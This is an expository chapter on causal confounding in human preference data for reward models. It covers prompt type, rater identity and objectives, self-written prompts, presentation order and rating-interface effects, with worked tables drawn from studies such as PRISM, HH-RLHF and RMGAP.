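In the pooled data, the more accurate response wins 68% of the time when it is longer and 59% when it is shorter. Even with accuracy held fixed, length seems to raise the win rate by nine percentage points. This difference comes from the path style ← prompt → label, because factual prompts both make the accurate response longer and increase the effect of accuracy on the label. The analyst therefore has to hold the kind of prompt fixed as well.

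Real preference datasets differ in this way. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes raise the predicted win rate on Reddit and on Chatbot Arena, a site like compar:IA, but lower it in HH-RLHF, an early dataset from Anthropic. Chatbot Arena users strongly prefer an informal tone, while PRISM's raters dislike it more than any other feature in the comparison. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report a similar contrast in tone in *Feedback Forensics*. They also measured how strongly each dataset favours the more verbose response, on a scale from −1 to 1. Chatbot Arena scored 0.16, and four sets of human annotations in another dataset, MultiPref, scored 0.30 to 0.37. The measure multiplies agreement beyond chance by the share of pairs in which one response is clearly more verbose, so the gap could come from the raters' tastes or from how often the responses differ in verbosity. Neither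 study claims that the features cause the choices.

Holding the prompt fixed does not always isolate the effect of response length on preference. If a project uses two evenly matched models for most prompts, but for coding prompts uses two unequal models, the better of which also writes longer responses, then length will appear to affect preference more for code. That difference comes from the choice of models. The project's graph would need an arrow from prompt to generating model, which the base graph lacks.

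Raters can create the same difficulty. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, HH-RLHF annotators judged responses to one set of prompts for helpfulness and responses to a noticeably different set for harmlessness. If a style wins on the first set and loses on the second, the cause may be the prompts or the instructions, and we can't tell which from the original labels. When users write their own prompts, a similar link between prompts and rating criteria can arise without anyone planning it.

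### Topic and tone

A dataset can also lack the comparisons needed to estimate an interaction. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of topic and tone. Language models tend to answer questions about work formally and casual questions informally, so informal answers to work questions and formal answers to casual ones are rare.

This is a failure of overlap rather than confounding. Both responses share a topic, so the topic's own effect on the preference cancels. But if both responses to a professional question are formal, the effect of tone cancels too, and the comparison gives no information about how formality affects preferences on that topic. If 1% of responses to professional prompts are informal and the two responses are drawn independently, only about 20 in 1,000 such pairs differ in tone. A reward model has to extrapolate from other topics, where raters may have the opposite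 preference.

As with truthfulness and instruction-following, the remedy is to generate the missing pairs, here by requesting informal answers to professional questions.

### Testing whether reward models follow the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark in which the right style depends on the prompt. Zhou and Li took existing prompts for chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four responses to each in different styles. A style is defined by choosing one of five levels on each of five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two of the four styles had to differ by at least eight levels in total, added across the five scales.

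A language model then read all four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. In a set explaining what armed robbery is, the prompt for a terse, highly formal definition comes from someone preparing legal documents, and the prompt for a chatty, much longer explanation comes from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so each of the 1,097 sets contains four responses and 12 prompts. Zhou and Li checked the mathematics and code answers so that the responses would differ in style, not correctness.

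Under this design, a reward model can't beat chance by always favoring the same style. Each of the four responses is the right choice under the prompt written for it. If a model always scores the longer or more formal of two responses higher, it is therefore right under one response's prompt and wrong under the other's. Any reward model that ignores the prompt has an accuracy of exactly 50% on pairs, and 25% when it has to pick the best of four.

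Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of reward models and language models acting as judges. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on pairs, at 69.97%. A much larger Qwen model that ranked all the responses at once was the most accurate at choosing among four, at 49.27%. Both follow the prompt to some extent, but far from reliably. RM-Mistral-7B scored 50.01% on pairs, no better than a model without access to the prompt.

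Paraphrasing a prompt also often changed how the models ranked the responses. Skywork's model put the four responses in the same order under all three wordings of a prompt 58% of the time, and the large Qwen model only 16% of the time. A model that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so consistency means little without accuracy. Together, the consistency and accuracy results suggest that the models respond partly to what a prompt asks for and partly to its wording.

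Skywork's accuracy was lowest on reasoning, at 65.85%, compared with about 73% on chat and safety. Zhou and Li suggest that derivations and code can vary less in style, which makes the right choice harder to spot.

The benchmark's labels come from how it was constructed, not from people choosing between responses. Language models wrote the prompts and responses and did most of the quality control, though the researchers inspected a random 20% of the sets by hand. A real user might have been happy with either response in some of the cases counted as errors. I expect this to lower the scores somewhat, but it would not explain why paraphrases change the order of the responses so often.

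### Weights that depend on the context

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, offer a general account of what a prompt does. They describe each response by a list of attributes, such as factual accuracy, politeness and length, and give each attribute a weight. In a Bradley-Terry model this becomes

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big[z_k(y_A) - z_k(y_B)\big]\Big)$$

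where *z* stands for the attributes and *w* for the weights. The weights depend on the prompt and also on the two responses. For a question that tests knowledge, accuracy should count for far more than politeness, and an irrelevant attribute should count for almost nothing.

On this account, ordinary training goes wrong because it minimises the average error over the whole dataset. If the preferred responses are often detailed, the model may give detail more weight for every prompt, including those where nobody wants it.

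The weight that labelers give to qualities such as accuracy can depend on the prompt. This seems to be a risk for reward modeling, but a normal Bradley-Terry reward model reads the prompt and can learn a different weight for each kind of request, given enough informative pairs. It would be a bigger problem if the weights also depended on the two responses. If the weight of accuracy in judging a response changes with the response it is compared with, A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, and no single score per response can reproduce that.

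Wang and colleagues also compared the reasons written by language model judges with those written by human annotators. When a judge chose the correct response, its reasons were flawed 20–30% of the time. The researchers therefore train judges on the human explanations as well as the labels. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead trains a decoder to infer the prompt from the response.

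### Prompts that ask for a certain length

If a user asks for one sentence, a page of text is a worse answer because of its length. A reward model that always ignored length could not penalise the page for being too long, or favour a longer response for its length when a user asks for a fuller answer. Ignoring length removes the arrow from length to label in the causal graph for every prompt, including those where the user's request makes the arrow legitimate.

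*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* reports that earlier corrections for length made reward models less accurate because they neglected this legitimate influence, and proposes adjusting the influence of length to suit the query. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges the problem as a limitation of its own method, since users sometimes ask for longer and more detailed answers. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and Sun (2025) treat resisting length bias and following length instructions as separate goals, and train for both.

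A blanket rule against long responses can fail even when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular length. In the mathematics experiments in *One Bias After Another*, correct answers averaged about 171 words and their expanded versions about 477. An older model favoured the expanded answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for verbosity, overcorrected and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

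A better rule would let length count to the extent that the prompt calls for it. Such a rule is hard to apply because people don't put everything they want into the prompt. The weight that PRISM participants gave length was correlated with their requests in other conversations, but Chen and colleagues detected no correlation with requests made later in the same conversation. The second estimate is imprecise, but some of the preference for a certain length seems to come from the person rather than the prompt.

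## Who rates the responses and who writes the prompts

If a taste for long or technical answers depends partly on the rater, it matters how each rater came to judge a particular prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw two graphs of this process. In one, the project assigns prompts to raters at random, so a rater's traits affect only the label. Raters still disagree, and the effect of a style attribute varies between them, but every kind of prompt gets the same mix of raters.

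In the other graph, people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, as on compar:IA. Their traits affect both the prompt and the label, which opens the path prompt ← annotator → label. Statisticians call this a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause, here the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of a population of medical experts and untrained users. The experts ask about niche topics, which get complex answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than other people do.

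To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose experts and laypeople each write 1,000 prompts. Niche questions make up 90% of the experts' prompts and 10% of the laypeople's. Experts choose the more technical of two answers 80% of the time and laypeople 30% of the time, regardless of the question.

| The more technical answer wins on | Prompts assigned at random | Self-written prompts |
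|---|---|---|
| Niche questions | 55% | 75% |
| Everyday questions | 55% | 35% |

In this example, nobody's taste depends on the question, so the 40-point difference comes entirely from who asked. When people write their own prompts, this difference makes technical answers seem better suited to niche questions.

Holding the prompt fixed still closes the path between style and label, as it did in the base graph. The 75% is a causal effect of technical style, but only for the people who wrote the niche questions. It is also the right figure for the finished product if the users resemble the raters, with experts asking most of the niche questions. If a hospital gives the product to its patients instead, the technical answer will win 30% of the time on niche questions, while the reward model will predict 75%.

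*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which introduced the collection of self-written prompts used earlier, tests how strongly people's traits predict their prompts. It sorts opening prompts into 22 topics and regresses each topic on age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth. About 1% of the coefficients would be significant at the 1% level by chance, but 11% were. For example, older participants asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. But 84% of small groups of similar prompts had at least as much demographic variety as random sampling would produce. One such group, around "Does God exist?", contained seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

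In PRISM, demographics only weakly confound the relationship between prompts and preference labels. Expertise and purpose probably predict a person's questions better than age does, so confounding may be stronger where people differ in expertise and purpose.

### When the prompt type matches the rater's objective

HH-RLHF is an extreme case because it has separate sets of prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and raters judged each set only by its own objective. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset under the opposite objective, using instructions based on the ones the human annotators had received. When GPT-3.5 judged by the original objective instead, it agreed with the human label 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between the dataset's researchers and its annotators.

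Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these counterfactual labels to vary the strength of the confounding. Their parameter ρ is the share of training comparisons in which the prompt's type matches the rater's objective. When ρ is 0.5, objective and prompt type are unrelated, and when ρ is 1.0, every prompt has its original objective, as in HH-RLHF. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, half for each objective. The reward models received the objective as an input but not the prompt type.

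They compared three architectures, all of which start from the same fixed numerical summary of the prompt and response, produced by Llama 3 8B.

The base model appends the objective to this summary and passes everything through one network. The multihead model computes a shared representation of the text without using the objective, then sends it to one of two output networks, one for each objective. This follows the causal graph, in which the objective affects how much weight a text's features get but not the features themselves. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. This is meant to remove traces of the prompt type, for which the objective is a proxy.

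The table gives accuracy on unseen comparisons, in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| ρ | Matched: base | Matched: multihead | Matched: adversarial | Mismatched: base | Mismatched: multihead | Mismatched: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 0.6 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 |
| 0.7 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 |
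| 0.8 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 0.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 1.0 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

As the match becomes closer, accuracy rises on matched cases and falls on mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data from the same collection would therefore think confounding had improved the model.

Changing the architecture helps as long as the training data includes some mismatched examples. At 0.9 there are about 3,000, and the adversarial model beats the base model by three points on mismatched cases. At 1.0 there are none, and all three models score below 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, with the adversarial model last. Each of its output networks was trained on only one type of prompt, and the data has no examples of how a rater with that objective would judge the other type. Changing the architecture can't fix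 this lack of overlap between rater objectives and prompt types.

People supplied the matched labels and GPT-3.5 supplied the mismatched ones, so lowering ρ also puts more of GPT-3.5's labels into the training data. Some of the improvement on mismatched cases may therefore come from learning patterns in GPT-3.5's labels. The theory predicts the collapse at ρ = 1.0, but the size of the recovery at lower values is less certain.

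Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge a more important limit: their models were given each rater's objective, which real datasets seldom record. An arena user may want a quick answer or entertainment, or may be testing whether the model can be tricked, and the vote looks the same in each case. Neither the multihead nor the adversarial model could be trained in this form without the objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest inferring it from raters' written reasons or earlier conversations.

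### What averaging over raters produces

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, the rater's objective, and the day of the week if it affects the choice. Random assignment stops hidden context from confounding the prompt, but the reward model still has to give a single score to a response that people disagree about.

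Their main theorem describes that score. Suppose a project samples all pairs of responses equally often, has unlimited data, and places no restriction on the reward function. Let *p(a, b)* be the share of raters who prefer *a* to *b*. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

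The left side rises with *r(a)*, so a response that wins more often on average gets a higher reward. The rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often voters place them above the others.

This ranking can misrepresent everyone. Say that equal numbers of experts and laypeople rank four answers to a medical question:

| Answer | Experts' ranking | Laypeople's ranking | Average win rate |
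|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1st | 4th | 50% |
| Plain | 4th | 1st | 50% |
| Half technical, half plain | 2nd | 2nd | 67% |
| Only advises seeing a doctor | 3rd | 3rd | 33% |

The reward model ranks the mixed answer first, although no rater likes it best. It also scores the technical and plain answers equally, although every rater strongly prefers one to the other. If the project had never sampled the fourth answer, the other three would have tied, each winning 50% of its comparisons.

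A compromise may be the best single answer when a developer can't tell the two groups apart. But comparisons also don't record how much each answer matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out because the majority's mild preference outweighs the minority's serious need.

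Suppose half the raters value an answer 3 points more than its rival, and the other half value it 1 point less. The answer wins 50% of the time and is better on average. If half the raters instead value it 1 point more and the other half value it 3 points less, it still wins 50% of the time but is worse on average. No method that uses only the raters' choices can distinguish these cases, even with more comparisons.

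Hidden context does less harm when it resembles ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking agrees with average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Expertise probably violates this assumption, because it affects how much raters value jargon far more than how much they value, say, correct spelling.

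A reward model can also infer the hidden context from the prompt. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, their models learned to score responses to harmful requests by harmlessness and responses to ordinary requests by helpfulness. The models could infer which objective applied from the same correlation that confounds the data, so the researchers relabelled half the data to remove this clue. Self-written prompts present the same trade-off, because they help a reward model infer who is asking but mislead it when a patient writes like a doctor.

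### Response traits and length in PRISM-X

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each wrote prompts in four domains and received answers from four language models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model, and the second was the same model fine-tuned on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences. The third also learned a separate numerical profile for each participant. The fourth had a written description of the participant in its instructions.

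The participants wrote their own prompts, and all four models answered each participant's opening prompt. Comparing those answers holds the prompt and rater fixed, so the back-door path cannot explain why one answer beat another. The path can still affect which people and topics the average covers.

Kirk and colleagues then examined which response traits were associated with being preferred. A language model scored each response from 1 to 10 on specificity, sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement), relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool) and opinionatedness. The table shows the change associated with one extra point on each trait, holding the other three constant. The first-choice figures use only the opening answers, while the ratings cover whole conversations.

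| Trait | Odds of being the first choice | The same, adjusted for length | Rating out of 100 | The same, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | ×1.57 | ×1.28 | +5.68 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | ×1.15 | ×1.10 | +2.73 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | ×1.17 | ×1.07 | +1.44 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness | ×0.96 | ×0.98 | 0.00 | +0.06 |

Each additional 100 characters in the opening answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57, even with the four traits held constant. After adjusting for length, most of the association between specificity and choice remained, but the effect of relationship-seeking on first choice was no longer clearly different from zero.

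Which column is closer to the causal effect depends on the causal graph. If specific answers need more words and people like long answers, length is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes part of specificity's effect. If a model's habit of writing at length makes its answers both more specific and more appealing, length is a confounder, and adjusting for it is correct. PRISM-X did not vary the traits separately, so its data can't be used to determine which graph is right.

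Length also accounts for most of the differences between the models. The personalised model's odds of being the first choice were 1.46 times the generic model's before adjustment for length and 1.14 times after it. For the model trained on pooled preferences, the ratio fell from 1.31 to 1.02. For the model with a written description of the user, which gave the shortest answers, it rose from 0.80 to 0.98.

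Kirk and colleagues take the personalised model's remaining lead as a sign that individual data helps beyond making answers longer. The evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the ratio of 1.14 starts at 1.00, and both fine-tuned models had the same adjusted ratio, 1.19, when participants ranked the models after full conversations.

Knowing the individual adds surprisingly little, given how much people disagree. One explanation is that most users share the preferences that matter. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that people's prompts partly sort them by preference, so a model trained on pooled data may already be somewhat personalised, especially if participants returned with the same topics and style. If so, the path from annotator to prompt carries the information that a personal profile would otherwise supply. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, but giving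 participants each other's prompts would.

### Sending prompts to experts and reweighting raters

Projects that hire specialists often send medical questions to doctors and programming questions to programmers. This adds an arrow from prompt to annotator, which the base graph lacks, and makes the annotator a mediator on the path prompt → annotator → label. In the medical example, if experts judged all the niche questions and laypeople all the everyday ones, technical answers would win 80% of the time on niche questions and 30% on everyday ones, and the gap would again look like an effect of the question.

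Strict routing produces the same pattern as ρ = 1.0 in the HH-RLHF experiment, since no layperson judges a niche question. This routing still makes sense if the goal is to measure correctness, which a doctor can judge and most patients can't. But when a doctor picks the better answer overall, the choice also reflects the doctor's taste for jargon. A project could instead ask doctors which answer is more accurate and patients which is easier to follow, and decide explicitly how to combine the two.

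Reweighting is another way to deal with an unsuitable mix of raters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) drew a panel of 145 from PRISM's raters, using the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. The panel's distributions of age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status each roughly matched those of the US population. They trained one set of models on the panel's preferences alone and another on all the raters' preferences, weighting each rater by the probability of being drawn.

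The models were tested against 75 principles produced by a separate, representative US panel. Across six ways of combining the rankings, models trained on the rater panel's data did better than those trained on weighted data, and both did better than models trained on data from all the raters equally. Using the rater panel discards about nine tenths of the raters, and the largest panel that satisfied the quotas had 145 members. Some of these members took part from outside the US, so the method assumes that seven demographic traits capture the differences that matter.

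Weighting of this kind changes whose preferences the average represents, but it does not close the back-door path, because raters still label responses to prompts they wrote themselves. To close it, an analyst has to weight raters within each type of prompt. In the medical example, giving each lay label on a niche question a weight of 5 and each expert label a weight of 0.56 restores the 55% that random assignment would have produced. But 1,000 labels weighted this way are only about as precise as 360 unweighted ones, and if no layperson had asked a niche question, there would be no lay labels to weight.

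### Designs that close the path

Assigning prompts at random removes the arrow from annotator to prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) did this in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, each of whom judged answers to 20 prompts drawn at random from a set of 60. But random assignment also removes the annotator's own reason for asking. Someone who needs a recipe tonight notices a missing ingredient, while an annotator who doesn't need it may notice only that one answer looks tidier.

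*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* emphasises that a rater's state can change during annotation. Randomisation therefore has to cover the order in which each rater sees the prompts as well. If the hardest prompts always come at the end of a shift, tiredness is correlated with prompt type even when prompts are randomly assigned to raters.

In a crossed design, several people judge the same prompt, or each person judges every kind of prompt, so we can see where raters disagree about the same material. HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, whereas Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts. Its annotators also wrote some opening prompts, for realism, and all the later turns. The causal path from annotator to prompt is therefore closed for the shared opening prompts but open from the second turn.

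Crossing raters with prompts reveals little about how raters differ if the responses are all alike. In the survey, the answers of 21 language models reflected a narrow range of values, and in 60–80% of cases four answers sampled from one model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised security over self-expression. A religious and a secular rater can't show that they disagree by choosing among four secular answers. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues therefore asked one model to write several responses at once, with different values in each.

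Researchers can also assign the objective itself. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a small study in which six annotators judged answers to coding prompts on behalf of a described persona and were told not to judge correctness. Each annotator saw both personas, both pairs of models, and both the original and the personalised prompts. If annotators follow the instructions, the objective no longer depends on who they are. But the label records what an annotator thinks the persona would like, which may be a stereotype.

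Language models could fill the missing combinations more cheaply, as GPT-3.5 did for HH-RLHF. However, when Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o a participant's profile and the four conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Participants' own ratings agreed with their rankings 69% of the time. The simulated rankings reproduced the overall order of the models much better than they reproduced individual participants' choices, but a study of differences between raters needs those individual choices.

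Recording raters' traits does not make the prompts less realistic. An analyst who knows each rater's expertise and purpose can hold them fixed, as long as every type of rater sometimes asks every type of question. But raters have to spend time on a form and give up some privacy, and recording traits removes confounding only from those on the form. Raters' written reasons for their choices can reveal some of the other traits, and annotators gave reasons for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment.

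A project could combine these designs by letting users write prompts and judge the responses, then having other people judge a random tenth of the same comparisons. If a prompt's author and a stranger with the same recorded traits disagree more often than two strangers do, something about having asked the question affects the label.

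## Presentation order and the rating interface

Randomly assigning prompts makes annotation less realistic, but randomising which response appears first has almost no downside. If the collector tosses a coin to set the order for each pair, the prompt, the responses and the rater cannot influence it. The graph then has no arrows into order, which makes order the least confounded cause in the graph.

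On public forums, earlier votes help determine where an answer appears on the page. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) draws a causal graph for such sites, in which earlier votes and display rank both affect the next vote. Its estimate of an answer's quality depends on the assumption that the only common cause of rank and votes has been measured. A rating interface that randomizes the order of responses doesn't need this assumption.

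### What randomisation leaves behind

Randomising the order removes its correlation with content, but raters may still favour a position. The Bradley-Terry model can include this effect as an extra term, δ:

$$P(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma\big(r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}} + \delta\big)$$

Suppose one response is better by a reward difference of 1. The table shows how often it wins.

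| Order effect δ | Better response first | Better response second | Average over both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% |

If a project always put the better response first, an order effect of 0.5 would make a reward difference of 1 look like 1.5. With random order, the better response wins 72.0% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of 0.94. Random order therefore makes the preference look slightly weaker than it is but doesn't reverse it. If the order effect is 2, the apparent difference under random order falls to 0.45.

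An analyst who knows the original positions can estimate δ and recover the full difference of 1. This is a good reason to keep the positions in the dataset, even when the order was random.

### Order effects in human choices

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), three to five annotators judged most pairs of responses. They rated each response separately, then chose one of six degrees of preference, with no option for a tie. After averaging, the second response was ahead in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. This difference is hard to interpret because stronger models may have appeared second more often.

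Slight preferences account for 3.7 of the 5.1 points between them. An order effect would produce this pattern because it matters most in close calls. An effect of 0.5 raises the first response's chance of winning from 50% to 62.2% when the two are equally good, but only from 95.3% to 97.1% when the first is better by 3 points. A small difference in quality could also produce this pattern. The second response received the higher helpfulness rating more often too, in 39.3% of tasks against 33.9%. This fits the explanation that stronger models appeared second, but annotators could see both responses when they rated them, so the order may have affected the ratings as well.

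In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) balanced the positions by showing people each pair in both orders. Their 75 raters chose the same position both times for 20% of pairs, counting only the position for which this happened more often. Random choice would give about 25%. Measuring the order effect requires the figures for both positions, because the effect appears as a gap between them. A rater with no order effect who prefers the better response 73.1% of the time would choose the first position twice in 19.7% of pairs, and the second position twice equally often. With an order effect of 0.5, the figures would be 30.9% and 11.4%.

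Counting reversals would not help much either. In this example, the rater reverses their choice in 39% of pairs without an order effect and 42% with one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed, using repeated judgments, that people are inconsistent even when nothing changes.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people answering multiple-choice questions chose the first of four options 20.9% of the time when the order was random, somewhat less than the expected 25%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, they chose it 38.2% of the time. The paper treats the difference as evidence of positional bias, but the interface always showed the correct answer first on those questions, so knowledge could explain the higher figure.

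Position can strongly affect choices between options that are otherwise alike. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment with four identical pairs of stockings in which people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and no one mentioned position as a reason. *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025) found that reviewers favoured images in certain positions, most clearly when the options were very similar. Responses from the same language model can also be very similar, so order may matter more when comparing them than when comparing responses from different models.

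Asking raters about order is unlikely to reveal its effect. In Wu's experiment, 50 people chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices. On some trials, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response.

### AI judges and the even split

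Order effects are easier to measure in AI judges, which can judge thousands of pairs cheaply. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) gave 27,734 pairs, with the two responses in random order, to three models that their developers have since replaced. GPT-5.1 chose the second response 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. If all the pairs were evenly matched, Claude's figure would correspond to an order effect of 0.46 in log-odds. Many pairs are not evenly matched, so the effect is probably larger.

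Wedgwood and colleagues took the human labels for the same pairs from existing datasets and assigned the responses to positions A and B after people had voted. This is why the labels split almost exactly 50–50 between the positions, so we can't use the split to measure order effects in people.

Even when a project randomises the order before people vote, an equal number of wins for each side shows only that order effects average out to about zero. If half the raters have an order effect of 0.5 towards the left and the other half have the same effect towards the right, each side wins half the time overall. The better response in the earlier example still wins only 72.0% of the time, because its win rate averaged over both orders is the same whichever side a rater favours.

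*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) gives an example of position effects that cancel out on average, in an AI model that compares pairs of statements. In one study, the model's average lean towards either position was only 0.003 on the probability scale, yet reversing the order changed its choice in 8.5% of pairs. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because repeating identical requests changed the choice only 1.4% of the time. The direction of the effect seems to depend on the question.

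Detecting an order effect in an individual rater takes many votes from that person, so it can't be done for a visitor who votes once on an arena. With 200 votes in random order, the standard error of a rater's share of left-hand choices is about 3.5 percentage points, so a true share of 60% would usually be distinguishable from 50%.

### Other features of the interface

Rating interfaces can display the same formatting differently. Language models usually mark bold text with asterisks, in a notation called markdown. One interface might show the marked words in bold, another might show the asterisks, and a third might remove them. Raters who like bold text may favour it in the first interface, dislike the clutter in the second, and have nothing to react to in the third. The reward model may still receive the same asterisks in all three cases.

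Most interface settings are the same for both responses, so they affect the label by changing how much a given difference between the responses counts, rather than by favouring either one directly. A time limit, for example, probably gives style more weight, because a hurried rater can see length and headings at a glance but may not have time to check a calculation.

*Artificial Aesthetics* (Karim, 2026) randomised whether 117 people were asked to choose among four anonymous models for the beauty of their writing or for personal use. Ratings of conciseness best predicted choices under the beauty instruction, and ratings of originality best predicted them under the personal-use instruction. The originality result is weak (p = 0.084), so the study only suggests that instructions change which style people choose. Instructions may also change how much presentation order affects judgments. AI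 judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first response more when judging relevance than when judging naturalness.

A visible model name belongs to only one of the responses being compared. Koo and colleagues found that GPT-4 chose whichever response came first, in both orders, for 17% of pairs with anonymous labels and 46% with real names. They did not test this on people, whom they expected to be unaffected. That expectation seems doubtful because people may have opinions about the companies behind the models. Karim hid the names for that reason.

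Raters did respond to other information on the page. When Koo and colleagues added a false statement that 85% of people preferred one of the responses, raters followed it for 47% of pairs, compared with about 25% expected from random choice. Showing vote totals in an arena might influence its labels in the same way.

### Comparing two responses or scoring one

The format of the question can also change the effect of style. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four language models as judges. Each judge first evaluated pairs of responses, either by comparing them or by scoring each one separately from 1 to 7. The researchers then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. A flip means that the judge then preferred the rewritten response. The table also shows how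 often the judges called a tie in a separate test where both responses followed all the instructions.

| Judge | Flips when comparing | Flips when scoring | Ties when comparing | Ties when scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

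Tripathi and colleagues combined the judgments from both orders, so a simple preference for one position does not explain the flips. When the worse response broke an instruction but sounded more assertive, scoring still reliably identified the better one, while comparison became much less accurate. Scores may look robust partly because they are too coarse to register small differences, but coarseness can't fully explain this result.

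The experiment included no human raters, but *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) provides some evidence that the format matters for people too. It reports that their ratings and rankings of the same responses sometimes disagree. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs to which they had given equal helpfulness scores. Its researchers take this as a sign that comparison captures finer distinctions, but Tripathi and colleagues' results suggest that it could also magnify irrelevant ones. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning people to compare or score responses that differ only in style.

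Judges may not use a tie option even when they have one. Koo and colleagues found that, given the option, the AI judge Vicuna called a tie in 99% of comparisons, while ChatGPT never did. Ratings can also depend on the order in which a scale lists its scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of five possible scores and found that some AI judges favoured the score listed first, while others favoured the one listed last.

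### Pooling datasets with different interfaces

If everyone in a dataset used the same interface, the interface can't confound the effect of style in that dataset, because it can't be correlated with anything else there. The estimated effect may hold only for that interface, though. If a developer pools datasets collected with different interfaces, the interface can become a confounder.

Suppose one project renders bold text and another shows the raw asterisks. The response with more bold text wins 60% of the time in the first project and 40% in the second, regardless of the question. The first project collected mostly how-to questions and the second mostly factual lookups.

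| Kind of prompt | Pairs with bold text rendered | Pairs with asterisks shown | Response with more bold text wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| How-to question | 800 | 200 | 56% |
| Factual lookup | 200 | 800 | 44% |

The display in the rating interface accounts for the entire 12-point gap that makes bold text seem better suited to how-to questions in the pooled data. Each project determines both its mix of prompts and its interface, which opens the path prompt ← project → interface → label. Analysing the projects separately removes the gap, as long as each project collected both kinds of prompt.

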